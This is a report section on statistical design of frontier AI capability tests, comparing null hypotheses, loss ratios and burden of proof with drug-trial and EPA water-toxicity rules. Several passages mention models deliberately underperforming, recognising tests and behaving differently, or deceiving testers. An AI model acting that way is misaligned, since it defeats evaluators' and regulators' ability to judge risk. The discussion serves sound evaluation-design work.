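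In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) argue that partial pooling often makes corrections unnecessary. Their main example is a programme for premature and underweight babies at eight sites. The programme's effect was significant at seven sites without a correction and at five with a Bonferroni correction. The Bonferroni correction widens each estimate's interval without changing the estimate. Partial pooling moves the estimates closer together, which makes extreme results less likely to mislead and loses less power than the Bonferroni correction does.

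Hong and colleagues used such a model to pool the tasks in their laboratory trial. Besides the 1.42-fold improvement described earlier, it gave an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all with a typical task. This is the probability of danger only if any help is dangerous. If help is dangerous only when it at least doubles performance, a lognormal curve fitted to their 95% interval gives a probability of roughly 13%. By the decision rule, someone with a loss ratio above about 7 should then treat the AI models tested as dangerous, although the trial found no significant difference. The calculation is rough, and it concerns a typical task rather than the whole workflow.

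The main weakness of pooling is that it can hide a dangerous area among safe ones. Suppose the model solves 60 tasks in cybersecurity and 40 in each of the other nine areas. Taken alone, the cybersecurity score implies a 98% chance that the true rate is at least 50%. Pooling lowers this to 61% with a spread of 5 points, and to about 10% with a spread of 3 points. *Statistical methods for the analysis of adverse event data*, a review of methods for drug trials, describes the same behaviour in Berry and Berry's model of side effects, which shrinks one large difference toward zero when the others are much smaller. In Amazon's study, where only the radiological plans showed material uplift, pooling across domains could have weakened the one positive finding.

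Cancer researchers face this problem when they test one drug on several cancers that share a mutation. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023) explain in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* that pooling results can bias the estimate for an unusual cancer and raise the false-positive rate. One remedy is to use a model that gives each cancer some chance, often 50%, of not belonging with the others and being analysed alone. Daniells and colleagues improve on this by basing that chance on how similar the cancers' results are, and by excluding clear outliers from the pool. In their simulations, this kept false positives at the intended level when one cancer differed from the rest, while still increasing power. An evaluator who fears danger in a single area should use a model of this kind and also publish the unpooled scores.

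Pooling also requires a reason to think the areas are alike. Sjölander and Vansteelandt note that if every hypothesis has its own cause, a hierarchical model does no pooling and gives no guidance about correction. They also show that when two tests share data, a strong result in one can count against the other. For example, if an unusually easy batch of tasks may have raised a model's scores in both virology and cybersecurity, a high virology score is partly a reason to discount the cybersecurity score.

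### Optimal alpha and the evidence threshold

Some statisticians keep the familiar significance test but choose its level by cost. If *P* is the prior chance that the null is false and β is the chance of failing to reject it when it is false, the expected cost of errors is

(1 − *P*) × α × (cost of a wrong rejection) + *P* × β × (cost of a wrong non-rejection)

Lowering α raises β, so a computer can try different values of α to find the one with the lowest expected loss. For a model at either 40% or 60%, when the null is that the model is below the threshold, this *optimal alpha* is about 0.5% when *L* = 1 and about 6% when *L* = 100.

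In *Optimal alpha reduces error rates in gene expression studies*, Mudge, Martyniuk and Houlahan (2017) tried the method in simulations of 15,000 tests with four samples per group, counting false alarms and misses as equally bad. When half of the effects were real and each was two standard deviations in size, optimal alpha made 2,100 errors. An uncorrected 5% level made 2,960, Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure 5,876, and Bonferroni 7,497, nearly all of them missed effects. The advantage disappeared when only 10% of the effects were real and each was half as large. Optimal alpha and both corrections then made about 1,500 errors each, because they found almost nothing.

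Mudge and colleagues conclude that their method makes corrections for multiple testing unnecessary. This is right as long as each error adds its own cost, as in their count, but it does not cover a release that a single dangerous area could make harmful. They also caution that the method is certain to be best only if every effect is either zero or as large as the size chosen in advance, an assumption much like the two fixed success rates in the running example. The chosen size greatly changes the relative costs that a given error rate implies. Across 203 published studies of gene activity in fish, the usual 5% level implied that a false positive was typically 3.1 times as costly as a miss if the chosen size was one standard deviation, but only about a fifth as costly if it was four.

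Kaur's method for tests with no harmful outputs comes from the same decision rule. For the developer to deploy the model, a clean result has to multiply the odds of danger by no more than

τ = 1/(*L* × prior odds)

Kaur considers a regulator who thinks an unsafe deployment is 100 times as bad as a delay and who starts from even odds that the model is dangerous. The test result must then cut the odds of danger by a factor of 100, which takes 915 clean trials when distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. If the regulator instead starts from a 10% chance of danger, the result only has to multiply the odds by τ = 0.09 or less, and about 478 clean trials are enough. The same τ gives the cut-off of 48 successes in the running example, because 47 successes multiply the odds of danger by 0.088, which is just low enough to clear the model.

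### Disagreement about the inputs

One objection is that nobody knows *L*. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to base thresholds on expected harm, which they calculate as the number of attacks, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm per success. For cybercrime, they start from an estimate of $500 billion in global damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they judge the evidence too thin to support any number.

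The cost of a false alarm is no easier to estimate. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of release decisions, tries a range of values for the cost of delay because it varies between companies and releases and nobody can observe it directly. People also disagree about which baseline to measure a model's harm against. A miss looks less harmful to a developer who counts only the harm beyond what rival models already make possible. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that, if such baselines keep shifting, total risk could rise undetected.

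The prior is also open to dispute, and it can change the best alpha even when the costs are known. Aisbett (2024), in *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels*, considers trials of a COVID-19 drug that costs $707 per patient and may prevent hospital stays costing $40,000. With those costs fixed, the best alpha ranged from 6% to 36% across four scenarios that differed only in the assumed distribution of the drug's true effect.

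These are good reasons not to trust a single calculated cut-off, but they don't justify going back to 5%. Any cut-off is best for some combination of losses and priors, and using a conventional one leaves that combination unstated. People can also disagree about the losses or priors and still reach the same verdict. In the running example, each extra success multiplies the odds of danger by 2.25, so two people whose loss ratios differ tenfold will choose cut-offs only about three successes apart.

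An evaluator can therefore report the loss ratio at which the decision changes and let readers compare it with their own. The table shows this ratio for four scores and three priors. Readers should flag the model if their *L* is above the ratio shown and clear the model if it is below.

| Successes out of 100 | 1% prior chance of danger | 10% prior | 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
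| 50 | 99 | 9 | 1 |
| 45 | 5,700 | 520 | 58 |
| 40 | 330,000 | 30,000 | 3,300 |

With 55 successes, anyone who thinks a miss is at least twice as bad as a false alarm should flag the model under all three priors. With 40, anyone whose loss ratio is below 3,300 should clear it. At 45, two people who both use *L* = 100 will disagree if one starts from a 10% chance of danger and the other from 50%, so they know to discuss the prior. For readers who can't settle on one prior, *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) combines partial pooling with imprecise probability, which uses a set of priors and gives a range of answers.

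Disagreements about costs matter more when safe and dangerous models are harder to tell apart. If safe models succeeded on 45% of tasks and dangerous models on 55%, a tenfold difference in *L* would move the cut-off by nearly six successes. Running more tasks would help because it would strengthen the evidence, even if people still disagreed about costs.

Aisbett suggests testing at several significance levels and linking a stronger response to each stricter level. With the below-threshold null, a developer might add monitoring after weak evidence of danger and stop deployment after strong evidence. If the loss ratio is the same at every level, the plan's expected loss is a weighted average of the expected losses of the separate tests. It therefore falls between those of the best and worst single levels, which is attractive to someone who doesn't know which level is best.

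### Very large loss ratios

Some people think *L* should be in the millions because a catastrophe would be so bad. Critics object that this would forbid every release, and they are partly right, because testing can lower the probability of danger only so far. Suppose 1% of dangerous models score like safe ones, because the evaluator's prompts fail to draw out the capability or because the model underperforms on purpose. With a 10% prior probability of danger, the odds of danger can never fall below 1 to 900, even after a million tasks, so an evaluator with *L* above 900 would flag every model.

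In that situation, the test doesn't help with the decision, and it is better to know this before paying for it. The evaluator can try to lower the 1%, for example with better prompting and positive controls, or look for other evidence of safety. Kaur recommends other evidence when a benchmark would have to be impractically large, and she takes 100,000 trials as the practical limit. For a harm rate of 0.01% and even prior odds, *L* = 100 requires 92,097 clean trials, while *L* = 1,000 would require about 138,000, which is over that limit.

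A flag also doesn't have to block release. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches High can still be released once its safeguards are good enough, so a false alarm leads to some unnecessary safeguards and a delay. If the only response to a flag were to abandon the model, a false alarm would lose all the good the model could have done, and *L* would be much smaller. Anyone who proposes a loss ratio should say which response they assume.

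### False alarms that reduce safety

False alarms are costly to businesses and can also make people less safe. An evaluator who flags everything soon loses credibility, and a developer who has dealt with five false alarms may not take the sixth flag seriously. Specialists who spend a month on a harmless model also have less time for a dangerous one.

The rule can account for these effects by adding them to the cost of a false alarm. Suppose that *L* = 100 and that each false alarm lowers by one percentage point the chance that the developer will act on a correct flag for one later, dangerous model. The expected extra loss is 1% of the cost of a miss, which equals the original cost of one false alarm. The cost of a false alarm therefore doubles and *L* falls to 50, but the best cut-off is still 48. If each false alarm lowers that chance by ten points, *L* falls to about 9 and the best cut-off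 rises to 50, which is still well below the uncorrected conventional test's cut-off of 59 successes.

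## How drug and water regulators chose

Regulators of medicines and wastewater had to choose null hypotheses and error rates long before AI developers did. In 2002, the European drug regulator advised against correcting for multiple tests when looking for signs of harm. In 2008, the US drug regulator began requiring makers of diabetes drugs to rule out a specified increase in heart risk. In 2010, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a test whose null hypothesis is that wastewater is toxic, so the discharger has to show that it isn't. Sewage agencies in California have challenged that test for years, which has left a good record of what happened after a regulator reversed the null.

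### Side effects in drug trials

A drug trial may compare dozens of side effects between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo. With a null of no difference and a Bonferroni correction, recording more side effects makes each one harder to detect. In *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), the European regulator, then called EMEA, wrote that when many tests serve as "a flagging device" for possible risks, adjusting for their number is "counterproductive for considerations of safety". EMEA accepted that this leaves the false-alarm rate uncontrolled, and expected reviewers to judge each flag by what they knew of the drug's pharmacology. It also gave p-values little weight for side effects, because a large difference in a serious harm should cause concern whatever its p-value.

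EMEA's advice changes when a safety measure supports approval or a statement on the label. EMEA then requires the same control of false positives as for a measure of benefit. In a trial that counts liver injuries among many other outcomes, a company that wants to advertise fewer injuries than with a rival drug has to adjust for the other outcomes it could have advertised instead, but a reviewer who notices more injuries than expected doesn't have to adjust. Both rules make it harder to mistake a harmful drug for a safe one.

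Running multiple tests inflates false positives only if someone can pick the most favourable result. If a drug has to succeed on every primary endpoint (main outcome), there is no such choice, so the European drug regulator, EMEA, requires no correction. It warned that effective drugs would fail more often under this rule, so the company needs a larger trial.

The agency, now the European Medicines Agency (EMA), consulted on a replacement for the 2002 paper in 2017, and *Multiplicity issues in clinical trials* is still one of its scientific guidelines. The advice on side effects supports using flags that aren't corrected for multiple testing in capability tests if a flag leads a reviewer to look more closely, as it does in a drug trial. The lack of control over false alarms would be much harder to defend if a flag automatically stopped a release.

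### Heart risk and diabetes drugs

In 2007, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski combined the results of 42 trials of rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug, and estimated that it raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. Most of the trials had been too small and short to show such an effect on their own. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded in December 2008 by adopting a reversed null for all new type 2 diabetes drugs.

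The rule set limits on the ratio of cardiovascular risk with the new drug to risk without it. Before approval, the company had to show that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for this ratio was below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run a further trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. Because the interval was two-sided, a drug whose true ratio was exactly at a limit had a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing.

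The two limits required very different amounts of evidence. In a trial with two equal groups, the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is about 2/√*d*, where *d* is the total number of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. For a drug that truly has no effect on risk, a 90% chance of excluding a ratio of *R* takes

*d* = 4 × (1.96 + 1.282)² / (ln *R*)²

By this calculation, a limit of 1.8 requires 122 events and a limit of 1.3 requires 611. The FDA in effect let companies sell a drug after the first 122 events and collect the rest needed for the 1.3 limit while patients were taking it.

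Saxagliptin shows both the strength of the rule and its weakness, which is that a reversed test protects people only from the harm it measures. In a trial of about 16,500 patients, published in 2013, the drug's risk ratio for the main outcome was 1.00, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.12, so it easily met the stricter limit. But hospital admissions for heart failure, which the main outcome did not include, were 27% higher with the drug.

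None of the trials run under the rule found an increase in heart attacks and strokes, and some drugs protected the heart. Empagliflozin cut cardiovascular deaths by 38% in a trial published in 2015. In 2020 the FDA moved to replace the fixed limits with requirements on how many patients a company must study and for how long. The decision rule in the previous section gives a reason for such a change, because a run of safe drugs lowers the prior chance that the next one is dangerous. This justifies asking for less evidence even if approving a dangerous drug would do as much harm as before.

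### Proof of hazard and proof of safety

Toxicologists call the ordinary test *proof of hazard* and the reversed one *proof of safety*. The biostatistician Irwin Bross compared them in a 1985 paper in the journal *Biometrics*, *Why Proof of Safety Is Much More Difficult Than Proof of Hazard*. Steven Millard also compared them in the same journal in 1987.

In the running example, proving danger and proving safety are equally hard if the model is equally far from the threshold. An evaluator using the below-threshold null needs 211 tasks for a 90% chance of flagging a model at 60%. An evaluator using the reversed null needs the same number for a 90% chance of clearing a model at 40%. Proving safety becomes harder when the tolerable effect is small, as it often is in toxicology, because the experimenter then has to distinguish a harmless substance from a slightly harmful one.

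In a 2014 review of statistics in toxicology, Ludwig Hothorn wrote that proof of hazard was still almost always used, although he considered it inadequate. One obstacle to replacing it with proof of safety is that someone must decide how much harm is acceptable. Wallace Erickson and Lyman McDonald worked out the reversed test for waste water in 1995, and a conference of 50 specialists that year saw many advantages in it. But according to the California Water Boards' *Synopsis of Peer Review of TST Approach*, regulators could not readily use the test without a limit on acceptable toxicity. EPA set such a limit in 2010.

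### The Test of Significant Toxicity

Many American facilities that release waste water, called effluent, have to test it on living organisms. A laboratory keeps some water fleas or young fish in effluent and others in clean control water, then compares their survival, growth or reproduction. It divides each group among several containers, called replicates.

In the traditional test, the null is that organisms do at least as well in the effluent as in the control water. EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Test of Significant Toxicity Technical Document* (2010) uses two hypothetical tests to show the problem with this approach. The less precise test would clear an effluent with a 20% effect (for example, growth 20% lower than in the control group) about 40% of the time. The more precise one would flag an effluent with only a 5% effect about 60% of the time. EPA had capped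 the false alarm rate at 5% but had never set a limit on misses.

The traditional method could also involve the correction discussed earlier. Laboratories normally test at least five concentrations of effluent against the control. In *Camarillo Sanitary Dist. v. State Water Resources Control Bd* (2025), the California Court of Appeal lists four approved statistical procedures for these comparisons, two of which include a Bonferroni adjustment. With five comparisons, the adjustment lowers the significance level for each from 5% to 1%. If the true effect at one concentration is 2.5 standard errors, the chance of detecting it falls from about 80% to 57%.

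EPA's new test compares the control with a single effluent concentration, the one expected in the river after mixing. The null hypothesis is that the effluent is unacceptably toxic. For chronic tests, which mostly measure growth and reproduction, unacceptable means an effect of at least 25%. For acute tests, which measure deaths over a short period, EPA set a stricter limit of 20%.

Under EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Test of Significant Toxicity Implementation Document* (2010), an effluent with a true effect of 10% should pass at least 95% of the time, which caps false alarms at that level at 5%. The margin, as this report uses the term, is 15 points for chronic tests and 10 for acute ones. The permitted miss rate for an effluent exactly at the limit depends on the test method. The last column of the table applies the same rules to the running example, giving the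 number of tasks needed to hold false alarms to 5% for a model at 40% and misses to the stated rate for a model at 50%.

| Permitted miss rate at the limit | Examples of water tests | Tasks needed in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Sea urchin fertilisation, abalone and mussel larvae, giant kelp | 266 |
| 10% | Acute survival of fish and water fleas | 210 |
| 15% | Growth and survival of mysid shrimp | 176 |
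| 20% | Reproduction and survival of water fleas | 151 |
| 25% | Growth of fathead minnows and green algae | 131 |

EPA set these rates by simulation. It first used more than 2,000 real tests to measure how much results vary under each of nine test methods. Then it ran more than a million simulations with different effects, amounts of variation and significance levels, and counted how often the effluent failed. For each method, it looked for the lowest miss rate that still kept false alarms to 5% at a 10% effect.

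EPA had reversed the null, but it still held the false-alarm rate fixed, so noisier methods had higher miss rates. A 25% chance of passing an effluent at the limit is far above the conventional 5%. The improvement was that EPA now deliberately chose a maximum miss rate and stated it.

An evaluator who copied these rules would reject the 100-task test in the running example as too small. Keeping false alarms to 5% for a model at 40% would put the cut-off at about 48%, and a model at the threshold would then pass 35% of the time. Meeting EPA's 25% limit would take 131 tasks.

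A 2008 draft of the water test instead fixed the miss rate at 5% for every method and let the toxicity limit vary. Outside reviewers advised EPA to base the limit on ecology rather than the test's performance, and EPA did so. An evaluator who raised a capability threshold because a benchmark had too few tasks would repeat the mistake in the draft.

Reversing the null also makes it easy to confuse the error rates, because alpha, which used to cap false alarms, now caps misses. EPA's executive summary stated the false-alarm rule backwards, as though an effluent with a 10% effect should pass no more than 5% of the time, although the detailed section on error rates has it right. Anyone writing a test plan can avoid this confusion by using the words "miss" and "false alarm" and giving the true level at which each rate applies.

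### False violations

Dischargers feared that the new test would produce more false violations. The Bay Planning Coalition's *CASA Members Ask State Water Board to Significantly Revise Proposed Toxicity Policy* (2012) describes a hearing where the requirement to use the test was among the objections. CASA, which represents California's sanitation agencies, still had concerns about the test when the state adopted it in 2020 but found the final provisions acceptable overall, according to its *State Water Board Adopts Toxicity Provisions*.

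Their strongest argument is about repeated testing. If an acceptable effluent has a 5% chance of failing each monthly test, and the tests are independent, it has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year and will fail about once every 20 months on average.

One reply is that dischargers can lower the monthly rate by paying for more replicates. The 5% rate applies when an effluent has a true effect of 10% and the laboratory only just meets the cap. The Los Angeles County Sanitation Districts' laboratory runs 20 replicates, though 10 would be enough to meet the cap. In *Evaluating Laboratory Performance with the Chronic Ceriodaphnia dubia Reproduction Toxicity Test* (2019), California's State Water Resources Control Board put that laboratory's false-alarm rate at less than 1%, which gives at most an 11% chance of a false alarm over a year.

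Another way to reduce false violations is to require more than one failed test. Under the board's 2019 draft rules, a discharger violated the monthly limit only if it failed more than one test in a calendar month. Two violations in the same month or in consecutive months led to an investigation of the source of the toxicity. Suppose a failed test leads to two further tests, and a violation requires at least one of those to fail as well. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the results are independent, the chance of a false violation is about 0.5% a month and 6% a year.

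This rule reduces protection only slightly. If the effluent is at the toxicity limit and each test misses it 20% of the time, the chance of finding a violation in a given month falls from 80% to 77%. The dischargers' 46% is the correct chance of a failed test, but it greatly overstates the chance of a false violation under such a rule.

### What later comparisons found

The board's 2019 analysis also summarises Fox, Denton, Diamond and Stuber's study of both methods' error rates in the water-flea reproduction test. When a precise laboratory tested effluent with a 10% effect, the traditional test had about a 30% chance of flagging it, compared with less than 1% for the new test. In imprecise laboratories, however, the new test raises more false alarms than the traditional one but misses less toxic effluent.

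Four of the six California laboratories with data from 2012 to 2015 could meet the 5% cap with 10 replicates, a fifth could meet it with up to 20, and the sixth could not meet it even with 20. Dischargers who rely on such a laboratory have a legitimate complaint, although they can change laboratories. Denton and Diamond, who made the comparison, were not disinterested, because they had also published the main journal article presenting the test.

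Real results give a more mixed picture than these probabilities. The board's staff applied both methods to 209 water-flea tests from six treatment plants.

| Observed effect | Traditional test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 3 flagged | None flagged |
| Between 10% and 25% | 5 flagged | 13 flagged |
| 25% or more | 5 cleared | None cleared |

The new test flagged ten more effluents than the traditional test. It stopped flagging three with small observed effects, but it flagged eight more in the middle range and the five with large effects that the traditional test had cleared. Dischargers were therefore right to expect more failures. Nobody knows the true effects, so we can't tell whether the eight extra failures in the middle range were false.

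The board's staff also reported that, in 984 California results, the new test never cleared an effluent with an observed effect of 25% or more, and never flagged one with an observed effect of 10% or less. The formula guarantees the first finding, because the new test clears an effluent only if the observed effect is below 25% by some multiple of the standard error. The finding doesn't measure the miss rate, which concerns effluents whose *true* effect is at least 25% but whose observed effect is lower. For the same reason, developers should not check a capability test against its own scores.

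### California's rules and the courts

California wrote the null hypothesis into its water-quality standard. Under the State Water Resources Control Board's *State Policy for Water Quality Control* (2020), the null for chronic toxicity is that organisms in the sampled water do no more than 75% as well as those in the control water. Water meets the standard if the test rejects this null and exceeds the standard otherwise, even if the data are inconclusive. The policy adopts EPA's error rates and allows extra replicates.

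Dischargers challenged the policy in federal and state courts. In August 2023 a federal judge refused to suspend EPA's approval of it, as Courthouse News reported. In December 2024 a panel of the California Court of Appeal also sided with the regulators, in an unpublished opinion. But in August 2025 another panel ruled that the state may not use the test to decide whether dischargers comply with federal permits, though it found the policy otherwise properly adopted.

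The court began by saying that toxicity has no definition apart from the method used to measure it. Federal regulations approve two measures for chronic tests, the highest concentration with no observed effect and the concentration estimated to cause a 25% reduction in growth or reproduction. The court held that the new test uses neither and so redefines toxicity. It cited EPA's own comparison of effluents with average effects of 10% to 15%, of which the traditional test classified 98% as toxic and the new test classified none.

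The dischargers thus won partly because the new test was more lenient in some cases, although they had complained that it would flag too much. The test could be stricter in some cases and more lenient in others because EPA had made two changes. It reversed the null, which makes noisy data count against the discharger, and it raised the tolerated effect from zero to 25%, which helps dischargers with precise data. The court objected mainly to the 25% threshold. It reasoned that if the threshold were only a statistical detail, a regulator could equally choose 99%. The court thought EPA was probably right that the new test was more effective and fairer, but that did not make the test an approved method.

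A regional office of the California Water Boards revised a draft permit in response to the ruling. In November 2025 the state's supreme court agreed to review the case. The court will decide whether the test violates federal regulations and how far courts should defer to the agencies' reading of them, according to the law firm GMSR's summary, *Camarillo Sanitary Dist. v. State Water Resources Control Bd*. The California Supreme Court (2026) still listed the case as pending in late July.

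### What capability testers can use

The dispute gives developers a reason to set the threshold and the null in separate steps. If a company reverses the null and raises its threshold in the same revision, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the new policy is stricter. The company could avoid this by applying the old and new rules to the same past models and publishing both sets of verdicts, as the board's staff did with the 209 water tests.

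Evaluators can also adapt the rule about repeated failures. Suppose that when a model fails, an evaluator using the above-threshold null runs two more tests on fresh tasks and clears the model only if it passes both. In the running example, this raises the chance of clearing a model at 40% in one area from 64% to 79%. It raises the chance of clearing a model at the threshold only from 5% to 5.2%, whereas accepting a pass on either retest would raise that chance much more. If the evaluator has enough tasks from the start, a single larger test works better than retesting. Retesting uses 172 tasks on average for a model at 40%, and one test of that size would clear the model about 85% of the time at the same miss rate.

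AI developers could use two limits, as the FDA does, with a looser one for release to a small group of users and a stricter one for release to everyone. This makes sense only if the developer can withdraw the model when later evidence is unfavorable. A company can shut off access to a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

Other parts of the water test are harder to transfer to AI models. The regulator wants to protect life in the river, and the number of young that a water flea produces is closely related to that. A score on a set of hacking tasks is much less closely related to the damage that attackers could do. Unlike the water flea count, the score can also rise because someone has found a better prompt, or fall because the model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms.

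Water laboratories also follow a standard method, with set species, minimum numbers of replicates and rules for rejecting bad tests. In the water-flea reproduction test, for example, at least 80% of the control animals must survive, and the survivors must average at least 15 young each. If either condition is not met, the test is invalid, whether or not it found toxicity. Capability evaluators could set a similar minimum score for the positive control that Kaur recommends.

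EPA could simulate realistic error rates because it knew how much test results varied. For water-flea reproduction alone, it had 792 tests from 44 laboratories. To do the same, capability evaluators would need different teams to test the same model repeatedly. The error rates in the running example include only the variation from using 100 tasks, so the true rates are higher if teams also differ in how well they draw out a model's abilities.

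## Who has to prove what in frontier AI testing

California's water rules place three burdens on anyone who discharges wastewater. The discharger has to arrange the toxicity tests, the tests start from the assumption that the water is toxic, and an inconclusive result counts as a failure. People who want AI developers to bear the "burden of proof" may mean any one of these, and a rule can impose one without the others.

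### Three burdens

The table separates the three burdens in four cases.

| Case | Null hypothesis | Who produces the evidence | What follows an inconclusive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 | No uplift | The developer | Nothing planned |
| Side effects in European drug trials | No difference from placebo | The drug company | The regulator can still act on a large difference |
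| California's water test | The water is toxic | The discharger | The water fails |
| OpenAI's tests of Astra, August 2026 | None stated | The developer | Stricter security and a pause in some work |

OpenAI itself produced the evidence about GPT-4, but the null hypothesis and the lack of a plan for inconclusive results both favoured release. With Astra, OpenAI stated no null, but it responded to uncertainty as it would have had to if the null were that Astra was above the threshold. As explained earlier, the response to uncertainty matters more than the stated null.

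### Who gains from a weak test

A developer's incentive to test well depends on who controls the test and who loses if it is inconclusive. Suppose the developer chooses the number of tasks in one area of the running example, and the significance level is 5%. If the null hypothesis is that the model is below the threshold, the developer releases any model the evaluator has not flagged; if the null is that the model is above it, the developer releases any model the evaluator has cleared.

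| Number of tasks | Below-threshold null: chance of releasing a dangerous model (60%) | Above-threshold null: chance of releasing a safe model (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 74% | 26% |
| 100 | 36% | 64% |
| 400 | 1% | 99% |

With the below-threshold null, a developer who mainly wants to release the model has no reason to pay for 400 tasks. A safe model passes over 99% of the time even with 25 tasks, and extra tasks only make it more likely that the evaluator stops a dangerous one. With the above-threshold null, the same developer needs a large test to get a safe model released. EPA gave dischargers the same incentive to run larger tests. Developers also have other reasons to test well, such as fear of lawsuits or of a real disaster, but a test plan is safer if it does not rely on those reasons.

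The incentive works only if the party that decides how many tasks the test includes also loses from an inconclusive result. Suppose a government institute with a small budget runs the tests. If an inconclusive result blocks release, the developer is held back by a test it can't enlarge. If an inconclusive result allows release, the developer benefits from the institute's small budget. One solution is to let the developer pay for extra tasks that the institute writes and grades.

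Reversing the null also gives the developer a stronger reason to make the model look weak. Suppose 40 of the 100 tasks are so hard that no current model could solve them. A dangerous model that solves 60% of the other tasks then solves only 36% overall, and the evaluator wrongly clears it about 94% of the time. With the original tasks, this would happen less than 0.1% of the time. With 400 tasks and the same share of impossible ones, the evaluator would almost certainly clear the model, because its overall success rate really is below 50% and a larger sample makes that easier to detect.

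Weak prompting has the same effect, and both methods work under either null. Reversing the null therefore removes the incentive to run too few tasks, but not the incentive to choose bad ones. People who don't profit from the release should choose the tasks and check them with a positive control. If the control also scores 36%, the tasks are too hard for a threshold of 50%.

### The case for putting the burden on developers

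Some people want AI developers to have to give evidence that their models are safe enough, as drug companies already must give regulators for new medicines, with a government body or an approved reviewer checking it. They usually point out that a small team of outside testers often looks for evidence of danger, and the company releases the model if they find none. The testers may find nothing only because they had too little time or access. The developer knows how it trained the model, has versions without safety training, can afford large trials and profits from the release.

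Critics reply that nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like for an AI model, so demanding one would amount to a ban. This is a serious objection to demanding proof that a model is safe in every respect. The objection is weaker for a single capability, because a threshold, a set of tasks and a significance level specify what the developer has to show. Some people who otherwise agree with the proposal prefer the term "burden of evidence".

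Drug regulation is also a controversial model, since its critics blame it for keeping useful medicines from patients. Some of them prefer aviation as a model, where the public widely accepts strict safety rules. But airlines can pass the cost of industry-wide rules on to passengers, whereas refusing a drug can do enormous damage to the company that makes it. Holding back a single AI model is more like refusing a drug, so a regulator who does it should expect similar pressure from the developer.

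Another worry is that strict rules will slow down careful developers while careless ones go ahead. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) accepts that some of the company's safeguards will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. This is a good argument for binding every developer, but it applies to any burdensome safety rule, so it doesn't favour one null over the other.

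A harder problem is that a model might deceive its testers. If regulators treat passing a fixed set of behavioural tests as proof of safety, developers have little reason to worry about a model that recognises those tests and behaves differently elsewhere. Regulators could reduce this risk by also considering other evidence, such as whether the training process discourages deception.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose a stricter default, under which regulators would halt development if tests reveal unacceptable danger or if the developer can't justify the assumptions behind the tests. For an existing model, evaluators assume that they have considered every relevant threat, that a model that fails the test tasks could not do the dangerous ones, and that they have drawn out the model's full abilities. Outside experts would review the developer's reasons for these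 assumptions.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is misuse by people. For a model that might cause harm on its own, they write that it is currently unclear how anyone could justify assuming full elicitation. Regulators who applied the rule strictly today would therefore have to halt development wherever that danger was a serious concern, and adding more tasks would not help. Someone with a very high loss ratio may welcome this, but it is a much stronger requirement than reversing the null in a statistical test.

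### Arguing that a model lacks a capability

A developer who accepts the burden of proof still needs a way to organise the evidence. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, written with the Centre for the Governance of AI, adapts this method to the claim that a model is too weak to increase the risk of cyberattacks.

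The developer first divides the total risk into risk models, each with an attacker, a way of causing harm and a target. In one, a technical non-expert uses the AI system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. For each risk model, the developer chooses practice hacking tasks that stand in for the real attack, and justifies them with expert opinion or by seeing how people perform on them. The developer then selects the evaluations and explains why they are sufficient, with evidence that the testers drew out the AI system's abilities and that it did not underperform on purpose.

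The Institute also suggests concentrating on the easiest risk models, because a system that can't manage those is very unlikely to manage harder ones. Under a reversed null, if one area could stand for all ten in the running example, a model at 40% would need 211 tasks instead of 3,820 for a 90% chance of being cleared. But this relies on the order of difficulty being the same for models as for people. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model acting on its own may cause harm in "inhuman ways" that don't require skill at the chosen tasks.

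The significance level doesn't cover mistakes of this kind. Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that the list of risk models is complete, 90% sure that the tasks are good stand-ins and 90% sure that the testers drew out the model's full abilities. If these judgements are independent, the chance that all three are correct is about 73%. If one is wrong, the model may still be safe, but the test no longer shows that it is.

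The Institute has less confidence in inability arguments as test results approach the threshold. It becomes more unsure whether the tasks represent real dangers, whether a model below the threshold is safe, and whether the model is hiding its abilities. For more capable systems, it expects developers to rely on other arguments, such as that safeguards prevent misuse. These arguments usually still depend on some claim of inability, for example that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

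### What companies do when they can't rule out danger

In 2025, developers began to apply stronger safeguards to models they had not shown to be dangerous. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company could not rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to require ASL-3 safeguards, the third level in its policy. Anthropic therefore released the model with those safeguards. That July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the agent had reached that threshold.

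Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists numerical thresholds for ruling capabilities in or out among the measures in one of Anthropic's system cards. Using both a rule-out and a rule-in threshold produces the three possible verdicts described earlier.

The company has since moved away from this approach. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, puts less emphasis on binary thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. An overall assessment can take account of evidence that no single score captures, but outsiders can't calculate how often it will miss a dangerous model.

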